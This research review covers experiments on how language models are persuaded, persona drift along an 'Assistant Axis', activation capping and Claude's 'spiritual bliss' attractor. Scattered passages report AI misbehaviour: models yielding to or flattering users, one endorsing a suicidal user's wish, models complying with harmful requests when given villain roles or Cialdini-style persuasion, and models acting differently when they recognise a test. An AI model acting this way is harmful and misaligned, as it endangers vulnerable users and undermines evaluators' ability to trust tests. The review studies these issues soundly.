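On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite strangers to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they answer it with a delta (Δ), so the forum has a record of which arguments persuaded them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 2,262 of these posts from a public collection and matched each successful reply with a randomly chosen unsuccessful reply to the same post, which gave 3,016 pairs. They showed each of eight models a post and one reply, told the model that it had written the post, and asked whether the reply had changed its view.

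To compare the models' verdicts with the deltas, they used Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Exactly half of the replies had succeeded, so p_e is 0.5 however often a model answers yes. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, so it matched the human outcome for about 59% of the replies. The worst, GPT-4o mini, had a kappa of 0.079 and matched about 54%.

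Sampling noise explains little of this, since seven of the eight models gave the same verdict at least 86% of the time when the researchers repeated the experiment. The models also erred in different directions. The error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 only about a third. We can't conclude from either figure whether models are easier to persuade than people, because the researchers fixed the human rate at 50% when they built the pairs.

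This low kappa is hard to interpret because the experiment has no benchmark for how well other people would do. The person who wrote a post knew how firmly they held the view and which other replies they had read. A stranger who saw only the post and one reply might not guess the outcome much better than GPT-5.5 did. Chen and colleagues point out that the models agreed with each other more (kappas of 0.19 to 0.55) than with people, and infer that models share a way of judging arguments. That may be true, but the models also had the same limited information. The human labels also contain errors, because a reply counts as a failure even if its writer persuaded the poster later in the exchange.

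The view being challenged also belonged to the person who wrote the post. The experiment tests whether a model can play a person who changes their mind, not whether the model's own stated values change.

### Which cues count

Comparing the cues is more informative than the overall score because it doesn't require predicting any one person's response. Chen and colleagues fitted one formula to the human outcomes and another to the models' verdicts, using features of the post and the reply. In the table, a number above 1 means that more of the feature goes with more changed minds, and a number below 1 means that it goes with fewer.

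| Feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links in the reply | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Longer original post | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Reply uses different words from the post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite wording in the reply, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 † |
| "We" and "our" in the reply | 1.03 † | 0.90 |
| "I" and "my" in the original post | 0.99 † | 1.16 |
| Bullet points or numbered lists in the reply | 1.06 † | 1.05 |

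† Could be chance.

Long replies with links persuade both people and models, and both are harder to persuade when the original post is long. They differ most clearly on novelty, as people changed their minds more often when a reply raised something their post hadn't mentioned, whereas models preferred replies that stayed close to the post. This matters for persuasion about values because, as Coppock found, new considerations seem to make people's changes of mind last.

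Chen and colleagues also conclude that models respond more than people to formatting, but their results don't support this because the two estimated effects are almost identical. The effect for models is statistically significant because the analysis pooled eight models' verdicts on every reply, while the effect for people just misses significance.

They then had GPT-5.1 label the appeals in each reply as logic, emotion or credibility. Replies that relied only on emotion changed people's minds 42% of the time and models' verdicts 24% of the time. Only about 60 replies (1%) were of this kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Appeals to credibility worked better on models when combined with other appeals. Replies that used all three persuaded people 57% of the time and models 66% of the time. Agreement between models and people was about as low for posts about values, which were 45% of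 the total, as for posts about facts or policies.

All eight models became more sceptical when the researchers told them to act as an outside observer and predict whether the reply had changed the author's mind. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from accepting about 80% of the replies to about 20%. People tend to show the opposite bias, since they think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the author is more inclined to concede because it is facing the challenger directly, in which case part of its apparent persuasion would be yielding.

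### A conversation that could move either side

In most persuasion experiments, only one side can change its mind. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) recorded both the person's opinion and the chatbot's before and after each session. Each of the 266 participants was given one of 50 contested questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement written by a model, some debated a chatbot that took a position, and some debated a chatbot that also had personal information about them.

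People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's moved substantially towards the person's. Both moved further when the chatbot had personal information.

The result for people is less surprising given the size of the groups, because the study could have missed an ordinary effect. The 266 people were split into three groups of around 90. The chance variation in the difference between two groups of that size is about 0.15 standard deviations, while a typical persuasive message moves people by about 0.1. The result for the chatbot is harder to dismiss, but it would be expected to move towards the user whether it was persuaded or only yielding.

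Turns in which people told personal stories were the most likely to change either side's position. This seems to conflict with the finding that emotional appeals have little effect on models. But Chen and colleagues counted personal experience as a source of credibility, and models gave credibility more weight than people did. Stories may persuade people through sympathy and models because they look like testimony. Neither study can confirm this, but it would explain both results.

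### Writing an essay and believing it

People can also persuade themselves. In induced compliance experiments, researchers ask people to write in favour of something they oppose, and the writers often become more sympathetic to it. Usually this happens only, or mostly, when people think they chose to write the essay. People who were ordered to write it can explain their behaviour by the order. The best-known explanation for the effect is Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, that people feel discomfort when their actions and beliefs conflict, and relieve it by changing the belief.

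In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on GPT-4o. In 150 separate chats, they asked for an essay in favour of the Russian president Vladimir Putin, an essay against him, or an unrelated essay about the normal distribution. They told the model that it was free to choose but that one kind would be more useful to them. Then, in a task they presented as unrelated, they asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales and told it not to base its answers on the essay. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating couldn't influence another. Ratings had varied by day and by account in pilot runs, so they collected all three kinds of essay in the same account on the same day.

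GPT-4o rated Putin much higher after praising him and much lower after criticising him. A second experiment with 900 chats compared offering a choice with giving a plain order. The table gives the average rating in standard deviations from the overall mean.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

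The gap between the two Putin essays was 1.76 when the researchers gave an order and 2.32, about a third larger, when they offered a choice. Choice would widen the gap in people too. But three-quarters of the full effect appeared under orders, where people usually change little. Lehr and colleagues accept that this is unlike human behaviour and may come from a second process, in which positive text in the context makes more positive text likely. They also had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 Putin essays, and found that differences in quality didn't explain the effect of choice. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports that the pattern also appeared with essays about the presidents of China and Egypt.

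In people, the effect of choice depends on a sense of having acted freely, so the researchers concluded that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human self. They did not claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that the context fully explains the results. They repeated the first experiment three times and added a condition in which the user supplied the finished essay. The ratings moved in the direction of the essay whether the model or the user had written it. This happened in the chat interface, through the API, and when a single message contained the whole exchange. If an essay the model didn't write also moves its ratings, there is no need to suppose that the model is reconciling its beliefs with its own conduct.

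That explanation, which Lehr and colleagues had already allowed for, is a good one for the first experiment but doesn't explain the second. Every request in the first experiment offered a choice, so repeating it can't show why a choice makes a difference. For the second experiment, Cummins and colleagues point to evidence that small, arbitrary changes to a prompt can have large effects. The offer of a choice was also more polite than the order, and it gave a reason for wanting one kind of essay. Phrasing both the offer and the order in twenty ways would show whether the choice matters or only the wording.

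Their claim that a model does not distinguish its own text from the user's is less well supported. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiments, an earlier answer made Gemma more confident only when it appeared to be Gemma's own. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) also reports a "self-attribution effect" in models' moral reasoning. The paper predicts that training against sycophancy should weaken this effect.

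Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, answer that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they offer new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence. The dispute about evidence is about whether authorship and choice have an effect beyond that of the essay's content. But even a large effect wouldn't establish anything like a self. Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which people defend what they have freely said, and they could continue that pattern without any conflict to resolve.

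The direction of the changes also fits dissonance theory badly. GPT-4o probably already had a low opinion of Putin, so an essay against him would have caused little dissonance. Yet its ratings moved almost as far after that essay as after the one in his favour, and the choice strengthened both effects by similar amounts. These results fit better with another human theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, and with the simpler idea that the model's ratings follow the tone of the preceding text.

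### Models have read the experiments

Festinger's theory and the experiments that followed it are standard material in introductory psychology courses. The published results are almost certainly in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet, so when the model behaves like a human volunteer, it could be repeating them.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, built an experiment to separate these possibilities, starting from Solomon Asch's study of conformity. Asch's volunteers had the easy task of saying which of three lines matched another, but first they heard several people, secretly working with him, all give the same wrong answer. About a third of the volunteers' answers went along with the group. In Bose's version, five scripted participants write the wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model replies.

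To make the test useful, researchers can vary whether the prompt names the experiment or presents it as a routine group task, and whether the task is the textbook one or an invented equivalent, such as matching strings of symbols instead of lines. If the effect appears only when the prompt names the experiment, the model may be playing the part of a volunteer. If it disappears with invented material, the model may be recalling the original experiment.

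| Model | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 83.3% | 39.2% |

Without the name, none of the three models followed the group more than about 1% of the time. With it, gpt-oss-120B followed the group far more often than people do. In some replies it gave the correct answer and then said it was following the consensus anyway. Llama 3.3 70B behaved similarly only when the prompt also described it as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony. It then conformed 46.2% of the time on the textbook task but 3.8% on the invented one, as one would expect if it was recalling Asch's study.

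Bose, an independent researcher who tested only models with publicly available weights, is cautious about interpreting the effect of the study's name. The label includes the word "conformity", so it may work as an instruction to conform, whether or not the model recognises the study. Bose proposes a later test that gives the task the wrong label, which would help to separate recognising the study from following the label as an instruction.

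The sunk-cost effect, in which people keep funding a failing project because of what they have already spent, never appeared in gpt-oss-120B. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses, appeared only when the prompt named it, and was stronger on invented material. The model often refused to take part in the test of favouritism towards an arbitrary group.

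In anchoring, people's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. For quantities that gpt-oss-120B knew, the number had no effect. For invented quantities, its estimates followed the number almost completely, but this could be sensible, since the number was the only information it had. Inventing the quantities prevented recall but also took away the model's knowledge, so the two versions were no longer the same test.

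Obedience experiments are even harder to repeat on models. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes how Stanley Milgram had 40 men give what they believed were electric shocks to another person because an experimenter told them to go on. Many people had expected volunteers to stop by 240 volts. All 40 continued to 300, and 26 went to the maximum of 450. A model taking the volunteer's role was probably trained on accounts of this experiment. Milgram thought obedience overrode his volunteers' moral training, but a model is also trained to follow instructions, so its obedience may not override anything. If it recognises that nobody is receiving shocks, carrying on isn't cruel. Bose cites research in which reasoning models carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when they recognised a prompt as unreal. If a model refuses, it may be because its safety training reacts to the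 topic, and the refusal would then be little evidence of how it handles authority.

Matching Milgram's 65% obedience rate would be weak evidence that a model behaves like people. He had only 40 volunteers, so his result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 78%. A model that obeyed in 55% of trials and one that obeyed in 75% would both fall within that range.

Researchers at the Wharton School reported in 2025 that several of the persuasion principles the psychologist Robert Cialdini described in people also make a language model more likely to agree to requests it would normally decline. Many popular books describe those principles, so the model may have learned these responses from its training text.

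New experiments avoid much of the problem of models reciting published results. Nobody had published the outcome of the conversations that Jiang and colleagues ran, so the chatbot couldn't have been reciting it. The ChangeMyView posts have been public for years, and models may well have read them. But recall should have raised the models' agreement with people, which was low. The most convincing design would run a new experiment on human volunteers and models at the same time, with predictions registered in advance, so that the models couldn't have learned the human results.

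### Direction, cues and size

The same influences often move people and models in the same direction. Longer and better-sourced arguments persuade both, and writing in favour of something makes both rate it more highly. This is evidence that models resemble people, but it is weaker than it seems, because any system that learned from human arguments would probably pick up which ones usually persuade people. The clearest exception is Asch's experiment, in which people sometimes deny what they can plainly see when everyone around them does. The models did this only when the prompt named the experiment. Peers can still sway models on questions with no obvious answer, as the peer-pressure experiments showed.

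Models and people differ more in how much weight they give particular cues. Models give less weight than people to novelty and probably to emotion, and more to credibility. Ordering GPT-4o to write an essay affects it nearly as much as inviting it to, whereas in people that difference is central. Researchers who use models in place of human volunteers should therefore expect them to reproduce the broad pattern but not the finer comparisons.

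The published comparisons exaggerate how much larger the effects are in models than in people. Lehr and colleagues describe their effects as far larger than any in research on people, and they are larger in standard deviations, at around 2 for a single essay compared with about 0.1 for a typical persuasive message. But the standard deviation among people reflects how much individuals disagree with one another, while the standard deviation across 150 chats with GPT-4o reflects how much one model's answers vary. The model's answers vary much less, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger effect size.

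The effect looks more modest in raw scale points. According to the Harvard Gazette, GPT-4o's rating of Putin's leadership was 1.5 points higher after a freely chosen essay in his favour than after one against him, and its rating of his impact on Russia was two points higher. If each essay accounted for half of the difference, it moved the rating by 0.75 to 1 point out of seven. That is a little less than Rand Paul's op-ed moved Republicans, and more than it moved Democrats, on a scale of the same length. Putin is a more familiar subject than the flat tax, so a one-point shift in GPT-4o's view of him is probably still large, but it is not twenty times the human effect.

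Models moved further than people in the two-way conversations and after essays they were ordered to write, but less under unanimous pressure over an obvious fact. How far they move also depends on the role the prompt gives them. Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to observe the argument instead of taking part in it cut its acceptance rate by about 60 points, more than most of the differences between models and people in these experiments.

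## Persona drift in long conversations

A model can also move away from its assistant persona over a conversation without being asked to take on a new role, which is called persona drift. For example, someone might ask about sleeping badly and then spend an hour describing a bereavement. The model's early advice may be brisk and qualified, while its later replies are more intimate, perhaps with remarks about what the model itself feels. Nobody has argued for anything, so an experiment that compares answers before and after an argument would miss this change. The nearest human counterpart is conversion through prolonged contact.

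Researchers also use the term "persona drift" when a model loses a role that a developer assigned to it, such as a sarcastic tutor. The methods are similar, but the drift can run in the opposite direction, since a model that stops being sarcastic may be returning to the assistant persona.

### Asking the same questions at intervals

The simplest way to detect drift from a model's replies is to repeat a fixed question. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own standing instruction, such as always replying in French or being very happy. To test the French-speaking copy at round five, they went back to the transcript, replaced the other copy's fifth message with a fixed question about what to do as a tourist in London, and had a program estimate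 how likely the answer was to be in French. The question never entered the original conversation, so it couldn't affect later rounds.

Across 200 such conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its instruction less and less and gradually took up the other chatbot's instruction as well. It drifted even when the other chatbot had no instruction. Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each earlier token gets when the network produces the next one. In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention going to the opening instruction stayed level within a reply and dropped each time the speakers changed. They could show only that attention to the instruction and adherence to it decline together, but a remedy based on the idea helped. It replaces the instruction's share π with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, so an instruction with 4% of the attention would get 20%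 if k were 0.5. Repeating the instruction before each user message worked better than this remedy late in the conversation.

In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model discussed 36 personal questions, taken from a study of how strangers become close, and filled in 14 psychological questionnaires after the 12th, 24th and 36th questions. Llama 3.1 8B showed no significant change on 23 of the 40 scales, compared with only 6 for the 70B version and 7 for the 405B version. Assigning a character made the 405B model somewhat more consistent but made little difference to GPT-4o.

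Choi and colleagues found that the larger models invented life stories for themselves, which then stayed in the context as if they were facts. The small models tended to say that they were AI systems and to decline personal questions, so they had less of a persona that could drift. The larger models weren't necessarily fundamentally less stable.

Free-text answers need another kind of score. *SPASM* (2026) asks simulated characters the same three questions throughout a conversation, about their concerns, emotions and motivation. It converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and calculates

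Drift_t = d( emb(r_t), emb(r₀) )

where r₀ is the answer before the conversation, r_t is the answer at turn t, and d is the cosine distance, which grows as the meanings diverge.

However, direct questions may miss part of the drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by members of the same group in which models still described themselves in character when asked, but no longer behaved that way in free conversation.

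### The Assistant Axis

Researchers can measure persona drift inside the model, without asking it anything. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the assistant's voice and a pirate's voice produce activations in different regions, researchers can use the activations to tell which character is answering. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *The Assistant Axis* to build a scale for three models with public weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Several of them work at Anthropic.

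They began with 275 roles, ranging from editor and lawyer to ghost and hive. For each role, they collected 1,200 replies by combining five instructions for playing it with 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each reply played the role fully, partly or not at all, and they kept only roles with at least ten usable replies. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in those replies to get a role vector, which is one point in the space. They found the point for the default assistant by asking the same questions with no role or with an instruction to behave normally.

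Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the one that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. The default assistant's distance from the consultants' end was within 3% of the full range, but it was well inside the range on the other directions.

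This suggested that the main way in which characters differ, as the network represents them, is in how much they resemble the assistant. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as a difference of means:

a = mean(default assistant) − mean(role vectors)

The position of a reply is its projection on that axis:

p = ⟨h, a⟩ / ‖a‖

Here h is the reply's average activation, ⟨h, a⟩ multiplies h and a entry by entry and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Suppose activations had only two entries, with the default assistant at (5, 1) and the average role at (1, 1). The axis would then point along the first entry, and a reply at (3, 4) would have a projection of 3, halfway between the assistant and the average role. The 4 would not affect the projection, because the second entry does not measure resemblance to the assistant.

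The axis was close to the leading principal component in all three models. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means because the leading component doesn't always separate the assistant from the rest, and didn't in an older Llama model.

When Lu and colleagues shifted activations away from the assistant end of the axis, the models more readily claimed to be the character in the prompt and invented names and birthplaces for themselves. At extreme settings, they often became mystical and theatrical. Shifting activations towards the assistant end made the models much less likely to comply with harmful requests that came with an instruction to play a villain. Base models also have a version of the axis.

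This direction is only one possible scale. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction and uses it only for measurement, without treating it as the unique direction of the assistant. Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that a single straight line captures the whole persona.

### Which conversations drift

To see how models move along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each topic, and repeated the experiment with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 as the user. The tested models had no standing instructions.

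In coding and writing conversations, replies mostly stayed in the assistant's range, though Gemma drifted somewhat when writing. Projections fell much lower in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This pattern held for all three models with all three simulated users.

Grouping the user messages by meaning showed that replies stayed near the assistant persona after requests for checklists or edits, technical questions, and practical how-to questions. Replies drifted after users disclosed emotional pain, asked for writing in a particular voice, demanded an account of the model's experiences, or pressed it to reflect on itself. One simulated user, for example, complained that the model was still "performing" its constraints.

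The users' own instructions may have exaggerated the drift. Lu and colleagues told the simulated users that their purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior". The instruction was the same for all four topics, so it can't by itself explain why they differ, but real people who want help with grief may not push as hard. The three tested models were also well behind the frontier, and Qwen's reasoning mode was off. Long coding sessions can also produce drift, as *ContextEcho* (2026) found across 23 models.

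### Whether drift has momentum

When a person converts, their new life story and new companions can deepen the change between meetings. If persona drift worked the same way, a model's position after each message would depend on its previous position, and each message would push it a little further in the same direction.

Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings and used these to predict the position of the reply that followed. The messages explained 53 to 77% of the variation in position (R²), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply.

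These numbers fit a model with little momentum. Write p_t for the position of reply t and m_t for the message before it. If drift accumulated, the rule would be

p_t = p_{t−1} + g(m_t)

and the latest message would predict the change well, because the change would be g(m_t). If only the latest message counted, the rule would be

p_t = f(m_t)

and the change would be f(m_t) − f(m_{t−1}), which also depends on the message before. Under this rule, if successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would explain about half as much of the change as of the position, or roughly 27 to 38%. Messages in a real conversation resemble each other, which leaves less change to explain, so 10% is about what one would expect.

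On this reading, a drifted model resembles someone who adapts how they talk to the company and changes again as soon as the topic does, rather than a convert. Results measured along the leading principal component also support this reading. Some therapy-like and philosophical conversations started low on that scale, and some writing conversations started low and moved back towards the assistant persona.

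The evidence is weaker than the two percentages suggest, though. The regression left out the model's previous position, so it can't show that the previous position has no effect. A message about panic attacks also indicates that the whole conversation is about panic attacks, so R² would be high even if the earlier turns mattered as much as the last one. Lu and colleagues also point out that the user's message depends on the conversation so far. A warm reply may invite a more personal message, which draws a warmer reply. Momentum could then build between the two speakers even if the model had none of its own, much as a convert's commitment depends partly on the people around them.

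One of their case studies hints that persona drift can persist. A user told Qwen to play an information broker who facilitates insider trading, and its projection dropped. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, and requests for explanations raised it. The projection returned to the assistant's range only after several explanations. Qwen had consistently given unethical advice until then, but once back in that range it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. The instruction to play the broker was still in the context, however, so the slow recovery may be due to that instruction rather than to momentum from the earlier drift.

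A direct test would combine the two kinds of measurement. Researchers could take a conversation that has drifted and a coding conversation of the same length, replace the last user message in both with the same neutral question, and compare the projections of the two replies. Any difference would be due to the earlier messages.

### Holding a model to its role

If drift is movement along an axis, researchers can try to block it. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping:

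h ← h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

h is the activation at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3 units of v and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The method therefore leaves ordinary assistant replies mostly unchanged.

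The researchers set the cap, τ, at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, roughly where the average assistant reply falls. They capped several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. On 1,100 prompts that combined a villainous role with a harmful question, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. Performance did not get worse on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly.

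The uncapped models answered 65 to 89% of such prompts harmfully, so a 60% cut would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of the answers harmful. Lu and colleagues also used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The prompts explicitly told the model to play a bad character, so these tests didn't measure drift.

The evidence on drift itself comes from a handful of replayed conversations. In one, a user became convinced that they were uncovering a theory of machine consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, it responded to the same user messages by hedging and nudging the user towards healthier behaviour. In another conversation, Llama without capping endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the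 world behind, while the capped version recognised the suicidal thoughts and suggested contact with other people.

Capping requires access to the network, which most users don't have. Anyone can remind a model of its role, and Leins and colleagues tested when and how to do so. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day, in a total of 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest stretch on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

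| What the model received | When | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Slower decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | Fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full role description again | Fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full role description again | When drift appeared | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
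| Instruction about the specific lapse | When drift appeared | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before reminding the model worked no better overall than reminding it on a fixed schedule, and with the trigger that Leins and colleagues chose, it took at least as many reminders. Telling the model what it had stopped doing was far more effective. But the model that wrote those instructions saw the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, so part of the 87% may come from tailoring the instructions to the test. The decline in the first row may not all be drift, because judges saw only the latest four turns, and a student who has already described losing their homework has less reason to bring it up again. Without human students playing the same part, the study can't show how much decline is normal.

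Models instructed to adopt a persona probably drift back towards their default assistant manner. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three models told to be sarcastic or cold did so over 100 turns. By contrast, the models Lu and colleagues studied drifted away from the default. Both results make sense if the user's recent messages gradually outweigh the developer's initial instructions, because everyday requests draw a model towards the assistant and confessions draw it away.

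### Whether values move with manner

A model that becomes more poetic or more intimate hasn't necessarily changed its answer about the nurse and the dying man. But Lu and colleagues found some evidence that a model's conduct changes along with its character. They opened 2,750 conversations with a role instruction and an unrelated question, then followed each opening with 440 different harmful requests. The further the opening reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the model complied. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation in compliance. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon complied more often, so distance seems to weaken the model's usual values without determining what replaces them.

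Other experiments show that a change inside the network can alter both what a model says and what it chooses. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) pushed a model's activations along a direction for altruism. Its language became more generous, and in a game where it could share $100 with another player, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found a direction that governs the assistant's choices between tasks, and the same direction governed choices in every other persona tested. Pushing the activations along it also appeared to make an evil persona's open-ended replies more evil. One explanation is that all the personas share the same machinery for preferring things, and the current character determines what is preferred. If so, a change of character could change values too. But both studies changed the activations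 directly, and natural drift may be too slight to have such effects.

Studies that follow values through a conversation have produced different results. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated people set values and had them talk to each other. Few moved away from their starting values, and with GPT-4o only 1.9% did under the study's strict criterion. That measure compares the first two conversations with the complete history, including those two, so it understates late changes. *Model vs. User* (2026) tracked how strongly models favoured one value over another, such as self-direction over security, at each turn. Even when nobody steered the model, it expressed a value strongly in its first reply and more mildly later, as the user's side of the conversation influenced it. Neither study measured whether the persona itself had changed.

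Researchers have shown separately that a model's character drifts and that the values it expresses can weaken over a conversation, but they have yet to measure both in the same conversations. Lu and colleagues leave the link between their axis and a model's values to future work. Their case studies come closest, since Qwen changed its stated view of its own consciousness as it drifted. But the user pushed back throughout, so yielding to the user could explain that change equally well.

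An experiment could ask a model moral questions at intervals during a therapy-like conversation and record its projection each time, with a coding conversation of equal length as the control. But the questions themselves might undo the drift, because a request for a one-word verdict is a bounded task, the kind of message that brings a model back towards the assistant. This may also explain why models that have slipped out of a role can still describe it correctly when asked. To avoid undoing the drift, the user would have to raise the nurse's dilemma as a natural part of the conversation, perhaps as something that happened to their own father, and a judge who saw only the reply would have to infer the verdict.

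## Sudden identity shifts and personas that reinforce themselves

Persona drift is mostly gradual, and a change of subject can bring a model back to its usual persona. Religious conversion goes further, because converts describe themselves as new people and other believers help keep them that way. A few reports about AI systems resemble conversion more than drift. Two copies of a model reached something like religious rapture while talking to each other, chatbots told their users that they had awakened, and AI agents on a social network appeared to found a religion.

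### Two copies of Claude

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a long report on tests of the model. In one test, researchers connected two copies and gave them almost no direction beyond remarks such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit, rows of emoji or near-empty replies. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a pattern of talk or character that conversations settle into from many starting points.

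Anthropic's 90 to 100% figure is for conversations that turned to consciousness, and it estimates only that "most" reached the spiritual stage. People often confuse the two. The online essay *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, for example, states that about 100% of such conversations reach bliss. Word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns do suggest that nearly all moved at least partly toward it, since "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them, about 54 times on average. The folded-hands emoji appeared in 42.5%, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

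The pattern also appeared in automated safety tests, in which another AI system gave Claude specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. About 13% of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. The conversations had a fixed length, so once the tester had finished its task, it kept talking with Claude more open-endedly. One conversation began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist terms and a few Japanese characters. Anthropic had not intentionally trained Claude to do this and had seen no other comparable state.

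This is fairly good evidence that the pattern exists, because it comes from hundreds of conversations and two kinds of test. But Anthropic was testing its own model and gives no rule for deciding when a conversation has reached bliss, so the 13% depends on someone's judgement. The pattern also depended on the conversation continuing. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks and before any mystical material appeared.

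Newer models may do this less. *Section 5: Model Welfare Assessment*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, appears to report less spiritual behaviour than in two earlier models.

### A small bias, repeated

The best-known explanation, in Scott Alexander's blog post *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), starts with image generation. When someone asks ChatGPT to reproduce an image exactly, then to reproduce the result, and so on hundreds of times, the people in the image turn into caricatures of black people, whoever they were at first. Alexander suggests that ChatGPT has a slight tendency to add diversity, which is almost invisible in one image but accumulates when each output becomes the next input.

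A conversation between two copies of Claude has the same structure. Alexander thinks their slight tendency is towards spirituality. Developers train Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious. Alexander sees a character with those traits as "kind of a hippie", and a model that imitates the character also picks up its other habits.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Let s be the spiritual share of one of Claude's replies, k the fraction of it that survives into the next reply, and b the share of the remaining text that Claude's bias makes spiritual. Then

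s_next = k·s + b(1 − k·s)

Suppose b is 0.05. Two copies give each other nothing else to talk about, so k is 1, and the spiritual share rises from 5% in the first reply to 40% in the tenth and 79% in the thirtieth. A person who wants help with a spreadsheet keeps bringing the conversation back to it. If that makes k equal to 0.2, the share levels off at about 6%, which the user would probably never notice. Even with k at 0.9, the share levels off at about 34%, so a little outside material in each exchange is enough to prevent the full effect.

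The calculation explains why the pattern is rare in ordinary use. It also fits the safety tests, since a tester that had finished its task probably brought in less outside material. But the explanation doesn't fully account for where the conversations end up. Alexander describes concern for animal rights as Claude's most consistent trait, and by the same logic two copies might have spent thirty turns on factory farming. He calls the idea "just a theory".

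One rival explanation is that Claude likes this state and steers towards it. When researchers showed Claude the transcripts, it described them as joyous and said such conversations should continue. But this praise doesn't show that Claude steered the conversations towards that ending, and the copies that were free to stop did so before reaching it.

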